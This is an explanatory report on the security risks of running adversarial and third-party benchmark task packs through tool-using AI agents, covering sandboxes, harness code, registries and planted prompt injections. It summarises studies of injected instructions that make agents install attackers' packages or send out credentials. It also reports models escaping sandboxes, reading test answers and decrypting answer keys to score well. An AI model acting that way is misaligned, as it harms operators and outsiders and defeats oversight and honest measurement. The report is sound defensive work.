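# Risks of running adversarial and third-party evaluation tasks through AI agents with full tool access

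## What an evaluation run contains and what can go wrong

An agent benchmark measures what an AI system can do with tools. The system under test is an *agent*, a language model that calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task. Typically, it requests a shell command, reads the output and requests another. The *harness* is the software that loads the tasks, starts the agent, passes on its tool calls and collects the results. A *grader*, either a program or a second model, decides whether the agent completed the task. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the evaluation and owns the machines, accounts and keys it uses.

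An agent's tools take real actions during a test, so an agent with a shell can delete files, install software, read stored passwords and contact other computers. Often the operator did not write the tasks. Benchmarks circulate as *task packs*, which bundle prompts, environment files, set-up scripts, graders and often reference solutions. Some packs contain *adversarial tasks*, which researchers design to provoke and measure harmful, deceived or out-of-scope behaviour. Operators therefore run agents in a *sandbox*, meaning any restricted environment for untrusted code or for an agent. How restrictive the sandbox must be depends on whose code and text the run contains, and on what that code and text could damage.

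### From generated functions to agents

The worry predates agents. In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. For each problem, a model received the start of a Python function and a description of its purpose, and wrote the rest. A harness then ran the completed function against unit tests. In the README of the *human-eval* repository, OpenAI described the harness as a program for running "untrusted model-generated code" and "strongly encouraged" users not to run such code outside "a robust security sandbox". OpenAI also commented out the line that executes the code, so that users would read the disclaimer before enabling it.

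For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran programs in a sandbox because public programs have "unknown intent" and generated programs are often incorrect. The sandbox was meant to stop programs from changing the host or network, persisting there, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. The team protected the host with gVisor, a container runtime that emulates the host's resources instead of sharing them. Firewall rules blocked every network connection except those needed to control the experiment.

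That arrangement suited a program that ran against a few tests and did not need internet access. *SandboxEval* (2025), a test suite for the environments in which evaluators execute model-written code, still concerned much the same setting. It adds the possibility that a malicious developer trains a model to produce harmful code.

A model tested on HumanEval never saw what its code did, whereas an agent reads the error from a blocked command and can try another way. The tasks are also broader. Terminal-Bench, a Linux command-line benchmark, launched with 80 tasks, including configuring networks, calling APIs and addressing security vulnerabilities. Its developers built the harness on the assumption that agents would run in sandboxes "given their current unreliability". They also invited the public to contribute tasks. This matters as much as the agent's tools, because the operator of a community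 benchmark runs strangers' scripts alongside the model's commands, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval's problems themselves.

### One run, from download to stored result

Two open systems illustrate the steps. Harbor is a framework and file format for agent tasks. Inspect is the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI models.

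A run begins when the operator fetches a pack. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a directory with an instruction file, a configuration file, an environment folder, a solution script and a test script. Authors can distribute collections of tasks through a registry, according to Harbor's *Core Concepts*. Harbor recommends thinking of tasks as software packages, and the comparison also applies to security, because whoever installs a package trusts its author and everyone else whose code the package uses.

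Inspect requires trust even earlier, because an Inspect evaluation is Python code that the operator imports into their own Python environment. Inspect Evals is a library that held more than 200 ready-made evaluations in June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Outside authors can also list their own evaluations in its register, which links to the code wherever it is hosted. The library's *Security Audit*, a set of instructions for vetting other people's evaluations, warns that anything that runs at import or install time has the user's privileges and sits outside any sandbox. The README of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) suggests keeping the model provider's API key in a `.env` file in the working directory, where any module that runs with the operator's privileges can read it.

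Next the harness builds the environment, usually a *container*, which is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel. The pack's author supplies the recipe, which usually starts from an image that someone else published. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* points out that a tag such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to a different image once the publisher releases an update, so two runs of the same pack may start from different software.

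The pack's author may also supply the network settings. If the pack has no configuration of its own, Inspect generates one without network access. A pack's own configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so an author can open the network by forgetting one line. Inspect also blocks mounts that would let a container write to the operator's directories, but the same configuration file can turn that block off. An operator who does not read the file leaves both settings to a stranger. Any set-up script in the pack then runs inside the container.

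The harness next delivers the prompt. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, which maps Harbor's files onto Inspect's, assigns the instruction file to the agent's input. The instruction is text, not code, but an agent with a shell can act on it by running commands. An author can also plant a *prompt injection* in other files in the environment, which is text written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.

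Once the agent starts working, it is easy to be wrong about where its tool calls run. Inspect's tools, agents and scorers run in the main evaluation process, and only the work they pass to a function called `sandbox()` runs in the container. The standard shell tool passes its commands to `sandbox()`, but a custom tool from a pack might not, in which case the container's network block does not apply to it. Inspect also offers an option named `local`, which adds no isolation; UK AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves it for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. During this step, the operator trusts the model's choices and the author of every tool.

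The grader runs after the agent stops. A Harbor test script must write its score to a file in the environment where the agent has just been working, so the operator is trusting both the task author's script and whatever the agent left behind. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which presents an auditing tool called BenchJack, classes trusting the output of untrusted code as a vulnerability and uses Terminal-Bench's reward files as an example. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a test of the protections in coding agents, has a stricter setup, with a fresh container for each trial and grading outside the agent's environment.

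Finally, the harness collects scores, logs and files and removes the container. The material the agent produced is now on the operator's systems, where people and programs will read it. It can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with it. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of each output stream from a command and still report success, so a grader can parse truncated output without any error.

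### Full tool access

*Full tool access* means permission to run shell commands, change files and use the network without a person approving each action. Coding agents do not normally start with this permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent requires approval for every file write and shell command by default. According to Anthropic, this prevents users from starting a large task and leaving it to run unattended.

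Benchmarks mostly run unattended. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* planned 2,500 trials, each a sequence of model turns and tool calls. A person could not review them all, and doing so would distort the measurement, because the score would reflect the reviewer's decisions as well as the agent's behavior. Unattended benchmarks therefore usually turn off permission prompts. Claude Code does this in its `bypassPermissions` mode, which Anthropic tells users to reserve for isolated environments such as containers and *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers with their own kernels.

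Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts accumulated. Its automated substitute, in which a model checks actions before they run, catches about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviours.

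According to Anthropic's documentation, permission modes determine whether a tool call runs, and isolation restricts what the command can reach once it runs. Full tool access removes the approval step, so isolation is the only one of these two protections left. The agent can still reach only what the isolation boundary allows. If it can run any shell command in a container with no network, mounted directories or keys, it can wreck the container but little else, as long as the isolation doesn't fail.

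### Third-party packs and adversarial packs

A pack is *third-party* if someone other than the operator wrote or modified it. It is *adversarial* if its tasks are designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A pack can have either property, both or neither, but people tend to call both kinds "untrusted" without distinguishing them.

An operator's own collection of bug-fixing exercises is neither adversarial nor third-party. Terminal-Bench's contributed tasks, such as building a Linux kernel from source or fitting peaks in a spectrum, are third-party for almost everyone who runs them, though these two involve nothing harmful. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) uses 30 small security tasks in which an agent inspects, triggers or repairs known defects. The tasks exclude live credentials, outside targets and internet dependencies. They were adversarial but not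 third-party for the researchers who wrote them. They become third-party as well when another laboratory downloads the same files, because "third-party" describes the relation between a task pack and its operator.

Much safety testing uses packs of the combined kind. *AgentDojo*, which Inspect users can run through Inspect Evals, tests whether malicious data in tool results can hijack an agent. *AgentTrap* (2026) contains 91 malicious tasks about add-on "skills" that agents load from third parties. Its harness replaces the agent's native tools with its own so that it can restrict and log every effect on files, shell, browser and network.

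The two properties call for different precautions. When the author is unknown, it helps to read the code, pin the versions and find out who wrote it. Those steps don't make a known attack harmless, because the attack is there by design, but containment helps. Under the audit instructions from Inspect Evals, a prompt that tells the agent to steal credentials or escalate its privileges is acceptable if it can plausibly affect only the container. When a pack has both properties, a reviewer who expects exploit code in a security benchmark will have a harder time noticing an exploit that targets the operator.

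### The threat model

Published threat models cover some of these risks. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking the integrity of benchmark scores, treats the agent and any untrusted code it invokes as the adversary and trusts the evaluation host, the operating system and the container runtime. *HarnessRisk* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the content or metadata of artifacts that the agent processes, but it excludes direct attacks on the infrastructure and assumes that the benchmark's own runtime is sound. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack surface more broadly, including the container runtime, configuration files, orchestration logic and scoring.

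Those choices fit the researchers' questions. An operator running a pack from an unknown third party cannot simply reuse one of them, because the benchmark's code may be malicious and the host also needs protection. The table below maps five sources of harm to four things they can damage.

| Source of harm | Operator's machine and files | Credentials and accounts | Scores | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
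| Hostile author or tampered pack | Code runs with the operator's privileges at install or import | Code finds API keys and sends them away | Grader favours a chosen model | Operator's machine becomes a base for attacks on others |
| Careless author | Script deletes the wrong directory or fills the disk | Task sends the agent after a key that nobody planted | Tests are wrong, or answers lie in view | Task names a real address or leaves the network open |
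| Harmful content by design | Attack code reaches the host if the sandbox fails | Agent obeys a planted instruction and finds a real key | Planted text sways a model that acts as grader | Exploit for a practice target hits a real system |
| Overreaching agent | Agent leaves the sandbox to finish its task | Agent uses a key it came across | Agent reads the answers or rewrites the score file | Agent attacks or deceives third parties to reach its goal |
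| Operator's misconfiguration | Writable mount, privileged container or `local` mode | Operator passes real keys into the sandbox | Old state or cut-off output distorts results | Sandbox has internet access that the task never needed |

The audit instructions tell reviewers to flag tasks that ask for something absent from the sandbox, such as "find the API key" where no key exists. A capable agent that cannot find the object there may start looking on the operator's machine or on external services. This can happen even if the task's author meant no harm and the agent is only trying to do what the task asked. The missing object also makes the score meaningless, because the task has no honest solution.

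Serious harm usually requires two of the conditions in the table at once. A prompt that demands a breakout is routine in a sound sandbox but dangerous in a privileged container, which is why Inspect Evals requires auditors to judge prompts and sandbox settings together. The second condition is most often misconfiguration, the one that the operator controls entirely.

Views on which row matters most have shifted. In August 2025, UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* named agents accidentally damaging infrastructure as the institute's primary concern at the time, although the institute was already testing for deliberate escape. By the summer of 2026, the overreaching agent had become the main concern, after test runs at several organisations reached outsiders. In one of those runs, at UK AISI, SecurityBrief UK reported that an agent persistently pursued its assigned objective by routes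 its operators had not intended.

### Malicious and accidental damage

A hostile author can choose a target. An accident deletes whatever is in the path, while a malicious script can search for API keys by name. The author can also hide the attack in very little code, and the Inspect Evals instructions remind auditors that one `eval()` call or one suspicious URL is enough. A hostile author can respond to defences too. For example, if a pack loads its data from a branch that its owner can edit, the owner can wait until the operator has finished the review and then swap the contents. A careless author's bug does none of this, and a trial run on a spare machine has a decent chance of exposing it.

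Attacks and accidents also differ in persistence, though not cleanly. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition is enough to explain a rise of that size, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. Accidents also accumulate with repetition. If one occurs in every thousand runs on average, an operator with 2,500 runs should expect two or three. But an attacker chooses where to strike and may need to succeed only once.

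Recovery also depends on the type of harm. A backup undoes a deletion, whether a bug or a saboteur caused it, as long as the run that deleted the data could not reach the backup. Restoring from a backup does not undo theft. If a key was copied, the operator has to revoke it and work out what the thief did in the meantime. The operator's backup also does not repair an outsider's server. If somebody notices that a score is corrupted, they can easily fix it by running the task again.

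Isolation works even when nobody knows what caused the problem. Anthropic argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can exfiltrate them from it, whether the cause is a user, a model taking a creative path or an attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish *inner protections*, which rely on the agent's own alignment, from *outer protections*, which constrain the environment. They find that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and they consider this the wrong assumption for security benchmarks, which test adversarial thinking.

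Intent still affects how strong the boundary must be. A weak boundary stops a script that wanders into the wrong directory, but not someone looking for a way around it. UK AISI warns operators not to rely on a restricted user account inside a container to hold an adversarial model, since a capable one may gain full control of the container. The overreaching agent is hard to classify because it looks for ways around the boundary without a malicious author behind it. Anthropic says that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. The operator therefore has to make the sandbox strong enough for what the model can do, even when everyone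 who wrote the pack is honest.

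## Code that arrives with a task pack

A hostile task pack can do damage even when the model behaves well, because much of the pack is code that the harness, Docker or a package installer runs whatever the model does. Some of this code runs before the agent starts and some after the agent stops. The damage it can do depends on where it runs and with whose permissions. The table lists the parts of a pack in rough order of execution and shows the usual arrangement, though harnesses differ.

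| Part of the pack | Where it normally runs | Whose permissions it has | Check that would catch abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset loader or evaluation module | Host | Operator's | Read it before importing it; load it on a machine that holds no keys |
| Image build file | Temporary build container | Usually root inside that container | Read each command; fix the base image by its hash |
| Compose file | Docker reads it on the host | Docker's, often root on the host | List every mount, privilege and network in the final configuration |
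| Set-up script | Sandbox | Container user, often root | Read the scripts for every step; do a trial run with the network off |
| Package dependencies | Wherever the installer runs | Those of the user who starts the installer | Fix versions and hashes; install before the run |
| Project settings for coding agents | Wherever an agent opens the folder | The agent's | List hidden files; mark the workspace as untrusted |
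| Test script | Sandbox | Whichever user the task names, possibly root | Read it; run it in a sandbox that holds no keys |
| Script that combines scores | Assume the host | Operator's | Replace it with a built-in metric |

### From download to final score

Loading a dataset is most dangerous when the loader is a program, as Inspect's evaluations are. Hugging Face's guide *Writing a metric loading script* covers an older version of the company's dataset library, in which metrics and datasets could also come with Python scripts. Loading one of these ran its author's code with the user's permissions.

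The Harbor format is safer at this stage because the harness can read a task's files without executing them. When an operator runs a dataset directly from a Git repository, Harbor resolves the requested version to a commit, copies the files into a cache and reads a manifest named `registry.json`. None of these steps runs code from the repository. However, if the repository is private, Harbor fetches it under the operator's identity, using whatever Git credentials are available in the operator's environment.

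A task's configuration file needs to be read as carefully as its scripts. Harbor's *Task Structure* shows that the file lets a task's author choose a prebuilt image, allow internet access, run the grader as root, define a health-check command and connect the agent to tool servers. The author can also name environment variables for Harbor to pass in from the operator's machine. Harbor prompts the operator to approve those variables, but this helps only if the operator knows what each one contains.

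The task author's commands usually run for the first time when Docker builds the image. Docker runs them in temporary containers, normally as root inside the container and with internet access. The harness's limits on the finished environment may not apply yet. If the author supplies a finished image instead, the pack contains no build instructions to read, so the operator has to inspect the image itself or trust whoever published it.

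Compose files, which describe groups of containers, need more care because Docker acts on them with its own privileges on the host. In an example from Docker's documentation, a compose file gives a web proxy read-only access to one configuration file on the host. A hostile author can mount the operator's home directory in the same way. The original Terminal-Bench format kept a compose file in each task's root folder. Harbor tasks need one mainly for GPUs or multiple containers, so an operator should ask why any other task has one. According to Harbor's *MCP Server Task*, Docker runs use the compose file whenever it exists, so an operator who has reviewed only the Dockerfile may have missed the file that gives the container access to the host.

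Banning all mounts would be simpler but would reject legitimate tasks. Meridian Labs notes that some published multi-service tasks declare Docker volumes, and Terminal-Bench's *Task Overview* lists a variable for where a task's logs are stored on the host. The reviewer therefore has to check which host directory a task mounts, if any, and whether the container can write to it. Elevated privileges are not a clear sign of malice either. *SandboxEval* cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with them.

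Set-up scripts run inside the sandbox. In multi-step tasks, Harbor allows a separate `setup.sh` for each step, so someone who reads only the first step will miss code that runs midway through the trial. These scripts may also be able to reach credentials. Harbor installs most agents directly into the task's container, and one of its examples passes the model provider's API key to the agent as an environment variable. A root process left running there by the pack's author could read the key, even if the container protected the host perfectly. Terminus-2, Harbor's reference agent, largely avoids this problem because it runs outside the container and sends keystrokes to a terminal inside it.

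Package installers can execute code during an installation. In Harbor tasks this often happens at the end, because the test script installs its own dependencies. An operator could therefore approve every line of a pack and still run code that a stranger published that morning. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* tests this route with a task in which the agent has to repair a project's dependencies and the installation is set up to send data to a collector. Claude Code triggered the transfer by installing packages, as the user had asked. Network isolation cut attack success from 100% to zero, but it also blocked the package registry the agent needed, and the share of task checks it passed fell from 96% to 76%. Installing the packages in advance would avoid this trade-off.

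Coding agents often load instructions, tool definitions and other settings from the folder they open. During a Harbor trial, that folder is inside the container. But if the operator asks their own coding agent to review a downloaded pack on the host, the agent may load the pack author's settings, with the operator's permissions, before it has reviewed anything. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* cites a related disclosure, IDEsaster, in which an agent's file edits triggered unsafe behaviour in the surrounding code editor.

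In the final step, grading, Harbor copies the pack's test folder into the environment and runs the test script there, with any environment variables that the configuration assigns to it. These can include an API key for a model that acts as judge. A task can use a separate grading sandbox, which Harbor describes as an additional security boundary. The sandbox protects the grader from the agent, but it doesn't protect the operator from the test script, which the pack's author also wrote.

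A dataset may also contain `metric.py`, a script that combines the scores from all its tasks. According to Harbor's *Metrics*, Harbor uses the script automatically for local datasets and publishes it with the dataset. Another version of *Metrics* adds that Harbor runs it with `uv run`, which can install the packages a script lists before running it. The documentation of the script's inputs and outputs doesn't mention a sandbox. Because the script works on results from many containers, an operator should assume that it runs on the host until they have checked. Harbor's built-in sum, minimum, maximum and mean don't require a script from the dataset.

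### What the registries review

Harbor has two routes to publication, with very different amounts of review. Contributors who adapt an existing benchmark run agents on both the original and the Harbor version, compare the scores, test the reference solutions and submit the tasks as a pull request. The Harbor team publishes the dataset after approving the pull request. The submission steps concentrate on fidelity. The two sets of scores have to overlap, task names have to stay stable, and contributors have to record known bugs. This process is good at finding broken graders, but a script that passed its tests while secretly copying a key could meet these requirements and be published unless a reviewer happened to notice it.

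The other route is self-service publishing. On 27 March 2026, Harbor (2026) announced that anyone with an account could create and publish a task. According to Harbor's *Publishing a task*, everyone can see and use public tasks. The announcement describes no review between upload and first download.

Harbor's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits attacks on outside systems, the release of malware developed in a run, and, with narrow exceptions, live production credentials in task environments. The company may investigate suspected violations and suspend accounts. The policy explicitly permits untrusted or intentionally vulnerable code inside task environments, because the registry could not host security benchmarks without it. Enforcement begins when someone suspects a violation, which may be too late for the first people who ran the task pack.

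The registry helps operators confirm which files they have. It gives each published version a digest, which Harbor says is a SHA-256 hash of the archive. Two operators with the same digest have the same files, but the digest does not show whether those files are safe. An operator who reviews a pack and then runs it by its digest also knows that the author has not changed it since the review.

That protection is optional, because Meridian Labs' software for running Harbor datasets in Inspect uses the latest revision unless the operator specifies another. Privately maintained registries can offer even less protection, because under the format in Harbor's *Registries*, a remote task without a commit identifier follows the repository's default branch, which its owner can edit at any time. Harbor advises users to pin remote tasks to full commit hashes. The older Terminal-Bench registry had the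 same issue, and the sample entry in Harbor's migration guide gives its version as "head".

A task pack can carry a well-known benchmark's name but come from a different publisher. For example, Harbor's registry lists a subset of Terminal-Bench 2.1 that the company NovitaAI selected for a hackathon and published under its own name. NovitaAI discloses this in the listing, and there is no reason to think the pack is harmful. But anyone who runs it is relying on NovitaAI's copy as well as on the benchmark's original authors.

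Automated scanning could fill part of the gap, though a scan can be too general to help. Tessl's *honeybadge/harbor*, a page for a coding-agent plugin that runs Harbor evaluations, displays a security audit by Snyk. The audit gives a low-severity warning that the agent will read task instructions from outside sources. This is true of nearly every third-party benchmark, so the warning does not help an operator distinguish a malicious pack from a benign one.

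### Marking a workspace as untrusted

Even if registries leave most of the checking to the operator, the coding agent's own settings might provide some protection. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026) measures how much they do. Here "harness" means the software around a coding model, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, not the program that runs an evaluation.

The researchers examined 40 of these products and identified ten security mechanisms, including command allowlists, network isolation, file path restrictions, audit logs and *project trust*, which controls whether the agent accepts configuration, instructions and executable resources from the folder it opens. Of the 400 combinations of product and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and could not settle the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 were off until the user enabled them.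 An operator who reads that a product "supports" a protection therefore still has to check whether it is on.

The team wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks and planted malicious material in the files, tools and services around them. The user's instructions were legitimate, and every task could be finished without carrying out the attack. The team ran the tasks on six products, all using the same model, GLM-5.2, usually with a mechanism on and then off, with ten trials per setting. Separate programs then checked how much of the task the agent had completed and how many of the attack's intended effects had occurred.

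| Mechanism | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
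| Tool-server permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one product) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. For example, the denylist was tested on attacks that used the kind of commands a denylist can block. The row for automatic approval is the closest to full tool access, and it shows how much protection is lost without the approval step. In the "off" condition, a second language model reviewed the requests, so the 29.2% figure does not show how well a human reviewer would have done.

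Project trust harms usability less than it appears to from the results, because all of the lost task completion came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in any of its 40 trials once the researchers had marked the folder as untrusted. The other four products still passed every task check, and their combined attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

So the setting has little downside in most products and is worth using, but about half of the attack checks still succeeded. The results were nearly identical across four products, with 30 of 60 checks succeeding in each of Codex CLI, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and 31 of 60 in Qwen Code. This suggests that the setting reliably stops some kinds of planted material and does nothing about others. For instance, one of the project-trust tasks presented downloading and running outside code as a routine release check. An agent can act on such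 a suggestion wherever it reads it, even if it has refused to load the project's settings.

The same kind of setting can also work very differently between products. Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. In a command-allowlist task, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised program, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which the allowlist permitted. An operator would have to test the exact product and configuration they plan to use.

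These figures come from one model and simulated services, and most of the attacks worked only if the agent followed a misleading file or tool response. They therefore show little about build files, compose files or graders, which run without the agent's help. Marking a folder as untrusted does not change how Docker handles the pack's compose file.

### Probing the sandbox first

Testing what the sandbox allows is more useful for code that runs by itself. *SandboxEval* (2025) takes this approach and is designed for the scoring step, where an evaluation framework executes untrusted programs. A pack's test script also runs at this step.

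The suite consists of 51 hand-written Python tests. Nineteen look for exposed information about the system and its files, 17 check what a program can do to the file system, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or gaining root access. The team ran them on Dyff, an open-source framework for assessing AI systems. Dyff was already designed on the assumption that uploaded analysis code might be malicious. It ran such code as an ordinary user under gVisor, with limited resources and nearly all network traffic blocked.

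The sandbox mostly worked as intended. Every attempt at outside communication failed, the root user's home directory was inaccessible, and the tests found only two writable top-level directories. But the tests also found environment variables containing keys, internet addresses and hashes, which led the team to review whether the container needed them. Any grader could have read those variables without attacking the container.

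On a research laptop without the sandbox, every channel for sending data out worked, and so did the tests that forced the machine to restart or shut down. This comparison is a good reason not to try an unfamiliar pack directly on a work computer. The results for Dyff need slightly more caution because the team often avoided real damage by checking whether a program had permission to do something harmful instead of doing it, so some of the "denied" results are inferences. The suite also covers only common risks, and a sandbox that passes could still have a flaw that none of the 51 tests covers.

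### Evidence from neighbouring software

Cases from other kinds of software suggest what a hostile author could do. Chen and colleagues justified their sandbox partly by citing research that had found malicious programs on GitHub, where many benchmarks are also hosted. *SandboxEval* describes a flaw that the security company Tenable found in Composer, a Google Cloud service. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and Composer would have preinstalled it on every instance. The code could have run on millions of servers. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* lists three earlier benchmarks of poisoned agent skill packages, and *AgentTrap* is another. Researchers supplied the attacks in these benchmarks, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

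These examples show that people publish hostile code and that automatic installation can spread it. None of them is a malicious public task pack, and they provide no basis for estimating how many packs are hostile.

Task packs are in some respects less dangerous than software packages. A popular package can reach a vast number of machines through other packages that depend on it, whereas an operator usually chooses a benchmark deliberately. Most of a pack's code also runs in a container, while developers commonly install packages with their own permissions.

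It understates the danger in other respects. Evaluation machines often hold valuable API keys, so an attacker may not need many victims. Exploit code is also a much weaker warning sign in a security benchmark than in an ordinary package.

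## Instructions that turn the agent against its operator

A pack's build files and test scripts run whether or not a model takes part, but its text can do harm only if a model acts on it. The prompt itself can contain a harmful request, or a harmless prompt can lead the agent to a file, issue, web page or skill where someone has planted an instruction.

### From text to command

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. The harness starts this sequence with the developer's instructions, tool descriptions and the task's prompt. Suppose the prompt asks the agent to fix a bug described in an issue file. The model answers with short structured text that names a tool and the file to open. The harness runs the tool, adds the file's contents to the sequence and calls the model again.

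If the issue contains a line such as "install this package first", that line is in the same input as the operator's request. Labels show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect them, but nothing forces a model to do so. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new case of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

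The model's next output may be a call to install the package. The harness can check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right format, but it has no record of which sentence led to the call. With full tool access, no person checks the call either. The command then runs with whatever files, network access and keys the operator has given the agent, even though a stranger wrote the instruction. The problem may also be hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

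### Prompts that ask for harm

In a third-party pack, a stranger writes the prompt, but the harness delivers it as the user's message. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, so they detect nothing unusual when the instruction comes from the user. An operator who loads a prompt without reading it is in the same position as that employee.

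*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks, built as Docker images, with a working shell, file system, Python interpreter and browser. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a simulated colleague had bad intentions or the easiest solution was unsafe. The websites were local copies, so an agent could post a confidential document without making it public.

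The team tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 checked each transcript for unsafe behaviour, including failed attempts, while a script checked whether a specific unsafe change had occurred. GPT-4.1 judged 49% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs unsafe, the lowest rate, and 73% of o3-mini's, the highest. These rates exclude the 35–49% of tasks in which the agent failed before it reached the dangerous part. Including those tasks lowers the two rates to about 30% and 41%.

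The scripts ranked the models differently, detecting unsafe changes in 49% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 52% of GPT-5's, but only 32–33% for the other five models. A likely explanation is that the more capable models were better at completing the actions they started. A model that rarely attempts something harmful but usually succeeds could be worse for the operator's machine than one that often tries and fails.

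*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful prompts with planted instructions, using 3,876 attack tasks in simulated services. Claude Code, OpenClaw and agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK were more vulnerable to harmful prompts, whereas Gemini-based agents resisted them better. Harmful prompts succeeded most often against OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. Ordinary harmful prompts may succeed less often than these did, because the researchers used an automated attacker to refine the attacks against a stand-in agent.

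They also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused. The researchers suspect that these agents send several tool calls at once without considering the consequences of each. An operator who sees a refusal at the end of a transcript still has to check what the agent did before it.

### Instructions planted in task material

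Early tests of planted instructions could be misleading because they relied on attacks that newer models already resisted. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had not used during development. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, chat and banking environments, although they were developed only for the office.

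The model is now obsolete, but the result still matters for anyone choosing a sandbox. Resisting the attacks in a public pack is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks written specifically for it.

Later studies tested complete coding agents. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) planted unsafe instructions in six legitimate software issues from two Python projects, producing 696 malicious variants. They gave these to six combinations of agent (Codex Desktop, Cursor or Claude Code) and model (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6). The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%), according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

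An article on Daniel Vaughan's website about Codex, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), breaks the results down by type of attack. Instructions to install an attacker's package succeeded in 96.6% of runs, and those to weaken the project's rules for agents in 84.7%. The rate was 59.8% for scripts that would run again later and 24.9% for scripts that would overload the machine. The package attack was the hardest for the agents to recognise, which is unsurprising because installing packages is a normal part of fixing software.

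The 4,176 runs provide less evidence than that many independent tests would, because many of the variants were repeats in practice. Five of the six ways of delivering the instruction, including a PDF and a comment in source code, had exactly the same success rate, 72.2%. Translating the text into French or moving it within the issue made no difference. The results therefore depend heavily on the six original issues. Promptfoo also notes that the researchers used only one developer prompt.

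The wording and purpose of that prompt can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) compares how often attacks planted in repository files succeed when users make different requests. The table gives the success rates for the baseline wording of three requests.

| Request and location of the attack | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
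|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment (configuration file) | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests (test file) | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug (test file) | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

The attacks worked best when the agent was asked to prepare an environment or run tests, which benchmark tasks often require. The software around the model also affected how vulnerable it was. When asked to run the tests, GPT-5.4 was more than four times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode. Agents rarely warned the user during this task, and Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in only 2.5% of baseline runs.

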